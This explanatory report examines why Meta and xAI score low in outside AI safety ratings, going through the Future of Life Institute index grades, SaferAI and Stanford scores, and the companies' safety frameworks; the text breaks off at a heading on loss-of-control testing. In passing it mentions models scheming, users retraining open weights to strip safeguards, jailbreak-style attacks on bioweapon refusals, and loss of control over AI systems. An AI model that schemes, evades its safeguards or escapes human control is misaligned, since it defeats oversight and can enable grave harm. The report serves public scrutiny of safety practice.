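# Why Meta and xAI score low in outside ratings of AI safety practice

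## What the outside ratings are and whom they rate

Several organisations that AI companies do not control publish grades of how well those companies manage the risks of their most capable models. The best known of these outside ratings is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute is an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and since late 2024 it has asked a panel of experts to grade the main developers from A to F. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok, have usually finished near the bottom of the American group. Possible explanations are that both companies manage risk badly, or that the raters mark down developers who publish their models or give them an irreverent manner.

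### What the raters grade

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Future of Life Institute chose which companies to grade in 2026 using the 11 April rankings from Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare models' answers. It also considered which companies were still investing in frontier systems, and it wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. The nine it chose were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China; and Mistral from France. It did not grade the many smaller developers, so a low rank is relative to strong competitors.

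A safety framework is a company's published rules on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the aim as keeping the risks of developing and deploying frontier models at an acceptable level. The company names a harm, such as help with building a biological weapon, and sets a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which it must act. It then runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause that harm. If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to strengthen its safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm), guard the model more closely, or withhold it.

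Real frameworks vary a good deal from this outline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists other parts that many of them share, such as a timetable for evaluations, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for revising the policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Meta and xAI both have one.

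A framework sets out how a company promises to act. A model card, which some companies call a system card, is the document a developer publishes with a model on its tests, limits and safeguards. It is the closest thing to a record of what the company then did. Raters also check whether a company publishes its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a chatbot before any user writes to it.

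Releasing a model's weights is harder to classify as good or bad practice. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others let anyone download them. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies or apply its servers' filters and monitoring to them, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. But outside researchers can study an open model closely, and a hospital or bank can run one without sending its data to anyone else. Much of the debate is therefore about marginal risk, the extra risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

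### Why outsiders do the grading

Few laws oblige companies to disclose any of this. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) described a field with "no common regulatory floor" and a widening gap between firms. That has begun to change. New York signed its RAISE Act at the end of 2025, around the same time as an executive order from President Trump on preemption, the overriding of state rules by federal ones (Future of Life Institute, *Wrapping up 2025*, 2025). California has SB 53 and Illinois has SB 315. Some of these state laws are in force and others have yet to take effect. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

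Most of what companies have promised is still voluntary, and they can rewrite it. The 2026 index records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the voluntary system as starting to erode before governments have a durable replacement. The Future of Life Institute says it publishes grades because competition may reward profit over safety. It wants to make companies' practices visible and comparable and to put some reputational pressure on them in favor of safety.

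The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance and accountability, and information sharing. For the 2026 edition, they collected evidence until 3 June and also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the domains they know. They graded against absolute standards, with no fixed weight for any indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains, using the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

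Other raters grade narrower things. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores only the frameworks, using 65 criteria. According to Semafor, 0% means the framework does not mention a principle, and 100% means the company has carried it out in exemplary fashion. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores how much developers disclose about their models, and xAI tied for last place in it. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, tests the models themselves. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched at the start of December 2026, runs them through 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

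These ratings can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, a company can write an excellent framework and still release a model that a stranger can get to do almost anything. An index grade also doesn't certify that a particular product is safe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes this point to business buyers.

### Meta

Meta was already a social media company with billions of users when it began developing frontier AI, and it did not need to sell access to its models. Its Llama family, which began in 2023, made it the best-known American developer of open-weight models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended releasing model weights as a matter of both strategy and principle. Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cites this omission in explaining why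 the company's transparency score fell from 60 to 31.

In April 2026 Meta moved from Llama to a new line, Muse, beginning with Muse Spark. The evidence cut-off for the 2026 index was in early June, so the index covers only the first weeks of Muse and none of the later models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered the update, Muse Spark 1.1, in July. Muse Wonder followed in the autumn. In *AI #190*, the blogger thezvi thought some of its benchmark results were excellent but found the way Meta presented them suspicious. Meta also sells Muse Ember, a cheap model for repetitive work, at $0.10 per million input tokens (units of text), according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

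### xAI

Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. He wanted an AI that was "truth seeking" and had a "rebellious streak" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and the company built Grok to match. In March 2025 xAI took over X, formerly Twitter, and gained what *xAI Blasts Off* calls a ready-made base of users. Unlike with most rivals, people can question Grok on the same social network where they post. Some of Grok's worst episodes have happened there, and several countries temporarily blocked Grok over sexualised deepfake images of women.

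The company's name and ownership have changed since. On 2 February 2026 Musk announced that xAI would merge with his rocket company SpaceX. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Musk later said on X that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company, according to Republic World's *Musk Says xAI Will Be Dissolved as Separate Company*. SpaceX, which by then included xAI and X, went public in June. In the first week of July the AI business became SpaceXAI, and it now releases Grok under that name, according to the Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* (2026). Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* adds that official filings did not yet show the new brand. The 2026 index still uses the name xAI, as does nearly everything written about the company's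 safety record before the summer.

### Where the two stand now

In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Meta placed fourth of nine with a D+ and xAI seventh with an F, ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral. They were the two lowest-ranked of the five American companies. They were also the lowest-ranked American companies in both 2025 editions, though two Chinese developers scored below them each time. In early December 2026 the institute's home page still listed the July edition as current, but a successor may be close, since the last winter edition came out on 2 December 2025.

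### Two explanations and what each predicts

The first explanation concerns operational adequacy, meaning whether a company's actual safety practices are sufficient for the risks of what it builds. If Meta and xAI fall short, evidence gathered independently of the graders should also show it. Independent testers should find their models easier to misuse than rivals' models, public use should reveal harms, and staff should describe weak internal controls. Grades should also change when the companies' conduct changes.

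There is some sign of that last effect. In SaferAI's October 2024 ratings, Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta, but when SaferAI repeated the exercise in 2025, Meta had overtaken it. At the end of that year, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) singled out Meta's new safety framework as a step that might improve its disclosures, and in the next edition Meta rose from sixth to fourth. These gains are decent evidence that the raters aren't prejudiced against Meta, since raters with a settled dislike of the company would probably not have moved it up. They are weaker evidence that Meta's practice improved, because the raters were in large part rewarding a better document, and a company can improve its framework without changing what its engineers do.

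The second explanation is bias, and there are reasonable grounds for it. Axios points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns. One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another is whether a company prevents users from retraining its models to remove safeguards, which is nearly impossible for a developer that releases its model weights. Mistral, which placed last, told Axios that the approach penalises open-source work, since businesses that deploy its models can build in the controls they need. xAI could make a similar complaint about tone, because a panel of professors and campaigners may mistake rudeness for danger.

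If bias explains the scores, a developer that releases weights or lets its chatbot swear should score lower than one with comparable frameworks, tests and incident records that does neither. A developer that stops releasing weights should score higher even if it changes nothing else, and a courteous, closed company with a poor record should score better than that record warrants.

The July 2026 ranking alone cannot show whether companies score low because they release open models or because their documentation is thin. The three Chinese companies release open models, as MITSMR Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* notes, and so does Mistral. All four rank below Meta, but none of them has published a safety framework. Publishing weights is also different from publishing information. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26 on Stanford's transparency index despite their open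 releases. An open developer with thorough documentation, or a closed one with hardly any, could help show which explanation is right.

Both explanations are harder to assess when companies disclose little. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public material, cannot verify what companies claim, and concedes that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. A company that does careful work without disclosing it will therefore get much the same grade as one that does none. In 2026 xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition, so some of the fall in its grade could reflect what it withheld. Withholding information is itself a failing to a rater whose purpose is to let the public check what companies do, but it is a different failing from running a dangerous model.

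The institute keeps individual grades confidential and lets each reviewer weigh the indicators as they see fit, so outsiders cannot work out how much a given reviewer took off for open weights or a crude joke. Benchmarks avoid this problem because they apply the same procedure to every model. In Gray Swan's first results, open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Mistral's defence still partly holds, because a test of the bare model leaves out any controls a customer would add. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, says customers who download and host a model want it to behave reasonably by default.

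## How expert panels and framework scores marked Meta and xAI down

The Future of Life Institute has graded Meta and xAI in all four editions of its index, which makes it the longest record of outside ratings of the two companies. SaferAI and Stanford have also scored them, using different methods and narrower questions. The three raters rely on some of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it first appears.

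### How the institute arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition starts from 37 indicators, each covering one practice that outsiders can find out something about. Six are on risk assessment, nine on current harms, ten on information sharing, and four on each of the other three domains. The six domains count equally in the overall grade, so an indicator in a small domain can matter more than one in a large domain. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four on safety frameworks would make up about 4% of the overall grade, and each of the ten on information sharing a little under 2%. But reviewers can weight them differently, for example by counting a single incident more heavily than four benchmarks.

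Staff then compile a grading sheet for each domain, with a column for every company. In the entry on biological and chemical weapons, Meta's column summarises the company's safety report on Muse Spark. Meta had found that the model reached its "high risk" threshold without safeguards, and that safeguards brought the remaining risk down to moderate or lower. xAI's column summarises the model card for Grok 4.1, which compares Grok's results on biology and chemistry tests with those of other models but doesn't assign Grok a risk level. Reviewers can only give credit for what a company has written down, and the staff cited pages 15 to 33 of Meta's document and pages 3 to 4 of xAI's, though page counts are a crude measure of safety work.

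The sheets also list the parts of the EU code of practice and of the California, New York and Illinois laws that are relevant to each domain. The institute provides these as background, not as grading criteria. The grading scale describes absolute standards, so in principle all nine companies could get an A.

The survey went out on 20 April 2026. Sixteen of its questions concern whistleblowing policy, and the rest cover outside testing before release, the use of models inside the company, and safety teams and practices. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. The institute publishes the replies and copies the relevant ones into the grading sheets. A reply can therefore help a company in several domains, as well as on the indicator for whether it replied.

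Reviewers received the sheets on 3 June and could add a short justification to each letter grade. Only a few reviewers determine each domain score. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, grades from three reviewers were enough.

### Four editions of grades

The Future of Life Institute has kept the same six domains in every edition of its index, with small changes of name, but it has changed much of what goes into them. *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) used 42 indicators, including carbon offsets, and an 85-question survey. The July 2025 edition had 33 indicators, the next had 35, and the latest has 37. The number of companies has grown from six to nine, so a given rank does not mean the same thing in every edition.

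| Edition | Companies graded | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | F, 0.65, 6th | D-, 0.75, 5th |
| July 2025 | 7 | D, 1.06, 5th | D, 1.23, 4th |
| December 2025 | 8 | D, 1.10, 6th | D, 1.17, 4th |
| July 2026 | 9 | D+, 1.32, 4th | F, 0.65, 7th |

The domain grades behind those totals are as follows.

| Domain | Meta, Dec 2024 | Meta, Jul 2025 | Meta, Dec 2025 | Meta, Jul 2026 | xAI, Dec 2024 | xAI, Jul 2025 | xAI, Dec 2025 | xAI, Jul 2026 |
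|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | D | D | D+ | F | F | D | D- |
| Current harms | D | D+ | D+ | D- | D | D+ | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | F | D+ | D+ | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D- | D- | D | D+ | F | C- | D | F |
| Information sharing | F | D | D- | D+ | C | C+ | C | D |

In December 2024, neither Meta nor xAI had published a safety framework, and both scored 0.35 in that domain. xAI scored zero for risk assessment because it had published no substantive pre-release tests of its models. Meta had tested its models for dangerous capabilities and scored 1.50, but reviewers noted that it had not tested for autonomy, persuasion or scheming (a model hiding its real aims from its developers). They also objected to Meta publishing its model weights, because this lets people remove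 the safeguards.

Meta nevertheless finished behind xAI, largely because of the transparency domain. xAI answered the Future of Life Institute's survey and got a C in that domain, while Meta only pointed the institute to material that was already public and got an F. At the time, the institute deducted one grade step from the transparency grade of any company that did not engage with the survey. A step is worth about 0.3 points in one domain, or 0.05 in the overall score. If the institute applied the penalty to Meta, it accounts for about half the 0.10 gap between the two companies and kept Meta from getting a D-, which begins at 0.70.

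By July 2025 both companies had frameworks to grade, though xAI's was still a draft, and both frameworks got a D+. Going from 0.35 to a D+ in one domain adds at least 0.16 to the overall score, which is at least a third of each company's gain between the two editions. The rest of the gain came from other domains, but xAI still scored zero on risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's figures for that edition.

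In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute scored xAI above zero for risk assessment for the first time, giving it 1.18, the same as Meta. But xAI's score for current harms fell to 0.57, the lowest of the eight companies, and the institute singled out its exceptionally poor result on AIR-Bench, a Stanford benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. Meta scored lowest in information sharing, with 0.85. The institute attributed this to Meta's lobbying against several AI laws and its leaders' public dismissal of existential risk.

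A domain grade can cover different things in different editions. Lobbying counted toward governance in July 2025 and toward information sharing in December 2025. Between those editions, Meta's governance grade rose from D- to D and its information-sharing grade fell from D to D-. Moving lobbying from one domain to the other may explain some of that change.

### What reviewers said in July 2026

The latest edition is the first in which Meta outscored xAI, and reviewers gave reasons for most of the grades.

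For risk assessment Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-. Reviewers credited Meta with more internal and external testing, though it had not tested for manipulation. The institute also praised Meta's bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find flaws, because they now covered catastrophic risks. In 2024 they had focused narrowly on attacks on privacy. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing. xAI had published no data on how well Grok could do AI research, and its elicitation was weak. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance, for example by giving it tools or removing its refusals, and a tester who does too little of it can mistake a capable model for a harmless one. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on whether people do a harmful task better with a model than without it, on its flagship model.

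Meta's C- for its safety framework is the highest grade it has received in any domain. Reviewers thought its threat modelling was strong, meaning that Meta had worked out in some detail how a person could use a model to cause a particular harm. But they found that the framework narrows the range of risks it covers, deals inadequately with chemical and biological risks, does not disclose its thresholds and gives the board no power over deployment. The institute recommended that Meta set up a way to audit whether it follows the framework. xAI got a D. Reviewers saw some useful thresholds in its framework, but no defined decision-making authority and no advisory, audit or oversight body. They concluded that the thresholds were in effect not binding, because xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

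Meta's grade fell in only one domain, current harms, where it dropped from D+ to D-. The institute had added two indicators to that domain, on major safety incidents and military use. Reviewers cited a jury finding against Meta over children's safety and incidents with its companion chatbots. They gave xAI a failing grade over Grok's sexualised images of real people, including minors.

Meta got a D+ on governance. It had shared details of its whistleblowing policy, which reviewers found reasonable, but they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. xAI got an F. The Future of Life Institute gave no reason specific to xAI for this grade, saying only that the grades of the lower-tier companies were based largely on a lack of evidence.

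Meta got a D+ for information sharing and xAI a D, even though xAI had released some of its system prompts and Meta had released none. Neither had published a specification of how its models should behave. Reviewers described Meta's disclosure record as weak but noticed a shift in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI since its leadership changed. They thought xAI's conduct didn't match what Musk says about those risks. Meta also answered the survey for the first time in this edition, while xAI stopped answering it.

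Both companies received failing grades for existential safety, as did every other company outside the top three. Reviewers noted that Meta had begun to engage with extreme risks, while the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. On its web scorecard, the institute listed progress highlights for six of the nine companies and none for xAI.

The panel assessed Meta on its report for a model released that April, and xAI on an older model card, dated November 2025. This may have favored Meta slightly, although xAI could have supplied newer information through the survey.

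### Working the average

Readers can roughly check the overall scores from the published letter grades using the institute's scale, on which a C- is worth 1.7, a D+ 1.3, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0.

| Domain, July 2026 | Meta | Points | xAI | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | 1.3 | D- | 0.7 |
| Current harms | D- | 0.7 | F | 0 |
| Safety frameworks | C- | 1.7 | D | 1.0 |
| Existential safety | F | 0 | F | 0 |
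| Governance and accountability | D+ | 1.3 | F | 0 |
| Information sharing | D+ | 1.3 | D | 1.0 |
| Total | | 6.3 | | 2.7 |
| Average | | 1.05 | | 0.45 |

The published scores are 1.32 for Meta and 0.65 for xAI, so the totals calculated from the letter grades are too low by 0.27 and 0.20. The likely cause is rounding. The Future of Life Institute didn't publish the numbers behind the letters in July 2026, but it did in December 2025, when it always rounded down. Meta's 1.62 for its safety framework became a D+, although it was much closer to a C-, and xAI's 0.57 for current harms became an F, although it was closer to a D-. Averaging the December numbers gives 1.10 for Meta and about 1.17 for xAI, which match that edition's published totals.

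If the institute rounded the same way in July 2026, each letter marks the bottom of a band. A D+ covers anything from 1.3 to just under 1.7, and an F covers everything below 0.7. Meta's true average would then lie between 1.05 and 1.47, and xAI's between 0.45 and 0.95. Both published scores fall inside those ranges, which don't overlap, so rounding cannot have put Meta ahead of xAI. The exact scores can't be calculated from the letters because nobody outside the institute knows where in each band a company stood; an F for existential safety could be a 0 or a 0.69.

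The overall letters seem to follow the same rule. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C on the July 2026 scorecard, just below the 2.3 where C+ starts. (A line elsewhere in the report calls it a C+, apparently by mistake.) xAI's 0.65 is an F, as Meta's 0.65 was in December 2024, and both scores were 0.05 short of a D-. An F draws more attention than so small a margin warrants, though a D- is also a poor grade.

In December 2025, Meta and xAI received different letter grades in two domains, current harms and information sharing, but both sets of grades averaged 0.88. xAI's lead showed only in the unrounded scores.

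### Why the two companies changed places

Axios reported the July result as a climb for Meta and a fall for xAI. Meta's total rose by 0.22, but the company moved up two places mainly because the companies that had been just above it got worse grades. Meta would have come fourth even if it had stayed at its December score of 1.10, because the next company down, Z.ai, had slipped to 0.88.

The December scores were also very close, with xAI at 1.17, Z.ai at 1.12 and Meta at 1.10. If one of three reviewers changes a domain grade by a whole letter, the overall score moves by a third of a point divided by six, or about 0.06. The gap between xAI in fourth place and Meta in sixth was only 0.07, so xAI's lead meant little at that point.

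xAI's drop of 0.52 is far too large to explain in that way. Its unanswered survey is an obvious suspect, because the two domains where it lost the most were information sharing and governance, and both rely on survey answers. In December the institute had noted that xAI's reply described who oversees whistleblowing, how independent its investigations are and what protections staff have. None of that reached the panel from xAI in 2026.

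Z.ai offers a rough check on this explanation, because it answered both surveys and its grades in the same two domains still fell. Its information-sharing score dropped from 1.92 to between 1.0 and 1.3, and its governance score from 1.08 to below 0.7. xAI fell from 2.20 and 1.20 to the same two ranges. DeepSeek, which answered neither survey, lost 0.55 overall, slightly more than xAI. The top three companies' scores hardly changed. Reviewers seem to have graded the weaker companies more harshly across the board, for reasons the institute doesn't explain. Changes in the panel and rising expectations as disclosure laws arrived may have contributed. The missing survey probably lowered xAI's score somewhat, but most of the fall can be explained without it.

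xAI ranked below Z.ai and Alibaba because of its harm record, even though neither of those companies has published a safety framework. Both Chinese companies got a C- for current harms, while xAI got an F. That difference accounts for at least 0.17 of the 0.23-point gap in overall score between xAI and Z.ai. xAI's low rank is therefore due in good part to events that people outside the company could see, and not only to missing documents.

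Meta's clearest gain was in information sharing, from 0.85 to at least 1.3. Answering the survey and its leaders' change of tone may both have helped. Its framework score rose by less than 0.4, and the fall in its harms grade offset some of the improvement.

### SaferAI's scores for the documents alone

SaferAI's assessment is narrower. It rates a company's published framework as a plan for managing risk and doesn't count incidents or benchmark results. Its 65 criteria fall into four groups. The first covers how a company identifies the risks it should worry about, and the second covers whether it turns a vague tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds that trigger a response. The third, treatment, covers containment, safeguards and monitoring. The fourth, governance, covers who is responsible and who checks them.

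In October 2024 SaferAI gave xAI 0 out of 5 and rated Meta "very weak". Neither company had published a framework like those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so low scores were almost inevitable. By July 2025 SaferAI was scoring frameworks in percentages, with 100% standing for exemplary practice. Meta had 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, so the gap between Meta and xAI was small. xAI's rise from zero mostly reflects the fact that it had produced a framework.

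The Future of Life Institute's grades at the time were similar. In July 2025 it gave all three companies a D+ for their frameworks. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the institute had used SaferAI's assessment as its evidence for that domain. In 2026 the institute's own reviewers did the scoring, but they still used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence. When both raters fault a framework, they are often relying on the same evidence.

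The two have not always agreed on the order. By December 2025, the institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework 2.45, Meta's 1.62 and xAI's 1.50. Google DeepMind had by then added harmful manipulation and misalignment to the risks its framework covers, which one reviewer praised, so its higher score may reflect a better framework rather than a different view of the earlier version. SaferAI has also revised its ratings since July 2025, most recently in July 2026. Its scores of 22% for Meta and 18% for xAI are for the first frameworks the companies published, which both have since updated.

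SaferAI's method makes bias easier to check, because a rater can point to the sentence in a framework that earned or lost a mark, and someone who disagrees can read the same sentence. The institute's panel gives readers a letter grade for a whole domain and some selected comments. But SaferAI's narrower method is also easier to satisfy with written commitments alone.

### Stanford's transparency index

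Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is useful because it isn't built around catastrophic risk, so a company that dismisses talk of AI takeover could still do well on it.

Meta and xAI do badly on it too. In the latest edition, from 2025, xAI tied for last and Meta scored 31 out of 100, one point behind DeepSeek, which the institute gave a failing grade in July 2026. This is decent evidence that the institute's poor marks for disclosure don't simply reflect its views about extinction.

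The first edition of the institute's index used Stanford's 2024 scores as one of its transparency indicators, so the two were not independent. Later editions omit that indicator, so Stanford's 2025 result is a separate check on their grades. That result predates Muse Spark, whose safety report gave outsiders far more to read than Meta had offered for Llama 4. Meta's score of 31 fairly describes the company in 2025 but may be out of date now.

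Stanford's result is weaker evidence of whether either company is careless with dangerous models. Disclosing information about training data or how a model is used helps researchers, customers and regulators, but a developer can disclose little about its data and still test thoroughly whether its models could help with weapons. Its index score would drop for the missing disclosure without reflecting the testing.

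### What the raters could not see

The institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. The other two raters face the same problem, because all three work mainly from what companies publish. The institute also cannot assess how much a company spends on protecting its model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. It thinks its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, meaning the habits and attitudes inside a company that are hard to measure from outside.

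Meta's higher framework grade may be too generous, because reviewers judged a plan and had no audit showing that Meta follows it. The institute gave xAI an F for governance without pointing to anything specific that xAI had done wrong there, so that grade may be too harsh.

The grades for risk assessment show how the doubt can shrink when a company publishes more. xAI received zeros in December 2024 and July 2025 because it had published nothing substantial for reviewers to assess. Its engineers may have run tests without releasing the results, and outside raters could not have known. From December 2025 reviewers had model cards to read, so the D- in July 2026 is a judgement about the tests xAI chose to report, including which ones it left out. That grade is much harder to attribute to a lack of disclosure alone.

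## What the companies' own safety documents commit them to

The experts who graded Meta and xAI relied largely on the companies' own documents. Meta has published two main versions of its safety framework since February 2025, and xAI has published a draft and three finished versions. Both companies also publish reports on individual models. These documents are detailed enough to show what each company would have to do if a model turned out to be dangerous, which is sometimes not very much.

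### Meta's three levels of risk

Meta published its first framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, on 3 February 2025, shortly before an international AI summit in France. At the Seoul summit the previous year, it had promised to define which risks it would treat as intolerable. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy commended Meta for keeping that promise and for conceding that some models may be too dangerous to release. It also criticised the framework's "concerning omissions and ambiguities". Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026.

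Meta lists catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or heavy financial loss. For each outcome, it writes one or more threat scenarios, which are sequences of events that could lead to it, and names the capabilities a model would need to help cause it. Meta then tests its models for those capabilities. The 2026 version of its safety document has three outcomes for cyberattacks and fraud, three for chemical and biological weapons, and two for loss of control, where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability.

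An outcome must meet four criteria to get on the list. Meta must be able to identify a plausible path to it and simulate part of that path. The harm must be large, devastating and potentially irreversible. The outcome must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria keep the list short and testable, but they leave out harms that build up gradually, which Meta handles through other processes. The framework therefore doesn't cover most of the conduct that hurt Meta's grade for current harms, such as the incidents with its companion chatbots.

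Before adding any safeguards, Meta assigns each frontier model one of three levels, depending on whether the model "substantially contributes" to a scenario (is a material factor in the outcome) or "uniquely enables" it (is the essential controlling factor).

| Level | What puts a model there (2026) | Measure in 2025 | Measure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Release | Deploy |
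| High | Deploying it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop | Develop with mitigations |

Meta's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level. After Meta has added safeguards and assessed the remaining risk, either can ask for more tests, demand more safeguards or approve the release. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, whose approval Meta requires in a later passage. The board oversees product and regulatory compliance but does not vote on individual models. Meta can consult outside experts "where appropriate", but it needs no outside approval to release a model.

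### Whether Meta set the trigger too high

In its 2025 framework, Meta defined its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. One objection is that almost nothing uniquely enables a crime. Criminals with a capable model still need money, targets and accomplices, and they might have managed with other software, so Meta could nearly always argue that its model was not essential.

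Meta's safety documents include a scenario for AI-assisted break-ins to company networks, such as by a gang that steals data for ransom. In the 2025 version, the model had to compromise a corporate-scale network protected to best-practice standards, from end to end and without human help at any stage. A model that could only beat ordinary defences would have fallen short. In the 2026 version, the network needs only the security typical of its kind, and the model has to contribute substantially to the break-in, at a significantly lower cost or in less time than would be feasible without frontier AI.

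Meta tests for this in stages. The first stage uses simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must exploit a single weakly defended system to find a hidden string of text. Meta gives the model ten attempts at each challenge and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the model scores below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates it moderate or lower for these scenarios and stops testing. This threshold is quite low. If all the challenges were equally hard, a model with only a 13% chance of solving each one on a single attempt would reach it, because the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%.

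A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated high, and Meta will not deploy it until the company has run harder tests. For the ransom scenario, these include breaking into a realistic network of several machines with standard defences. The high rating would be confirmed, for example, if the model completed at least one such challenge from start to finish without setting off an alert.

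The complaint still has some force against this last condition. A model that took over the whole network but tripped one alarm on every attempt would not meet it, although many real victims have alarms that nobody reads. Meta says it will test whether a model can automate any single bottleneck in an attack, but it leaves that ability out of its examples of what makes a model high risk. Since these are only examples, Meta could be stricter or more lenient in practice.

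The 2026 trigger is much easier to reach than the 2025 one, and Meta's own models have reached it, so it is not simply too high. Meta rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that the July update also reached the high level before mitigation, though not for loss of control, and that Meta released it after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

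To lower a model from high to moderate risk, Meta requires strong evidence that the model's safeguards will hold up against attack. Its one numerical example uses BioTIER, which tests whether models refuse requests for information that could support the development of biological weapons. A model has to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical range of attacks to get round its safeguards. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions under attack and still pass, and it is hard to see how such a model could count as moderate risk. Meta calls these figures illustrative and may raise them for more capable models. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark refused 98% of requests on a bioweapons benchmark, far above 80%, but the 40% minimum is the one that matters against a determined attacker.

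### What happened to Meta's promise to stop

In 2025 Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical level and the company could not mitigate the risk. Meta no longer lists "stop" as the measure for critical models. The Future of Life Institute counts the 2025 promise among the pledges to pause that companies have weakened or voided.

In the body of its 2026 framework, Meta promises to continue developing a critical model only if it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Read literally, this still commits Meta to stopping when no such safeguards exist. The summary table has a softer condition, that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels". The table also limits the duty to protect a critical model's weights to what is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Meta put no such limit on protecting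 the weights of high-risk models, so the security rule is looser for the more dangerous models.

The critical category is also slightly circular, since a model can be classed as critical because Meta cannot mitigate its risk in the planned deployment, and the prescribed response is to mitigate that risk. Meta could resolve this by changing the plan, for example by keeping the model on its own servers instead of publishing the weights.

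Meta's new framework softened the "Do not release" label for high-risk models one day before the company launched Muse Spark, which it had rated high risk before mitigation. The timing looks suspicious, but the old rules would not necessarily have blocked the launch. The old threshold was harder to reach, and even in 2025 Meta described high-risk models as too dangerous to release in their current state, which left room to fix them first.

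In other respects the 2026 version is stricter, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a broader and more rigorous update. The most important improvement is probably the new definition of a frontier model. The 2025 version covered only models that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, so a developer trailing the leaders could have released one model after another without the framework applying. Llama 4 was arguably in that position. The 2026 version covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and any model likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in one of the risk areas.

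### How Meta tests for loss of control

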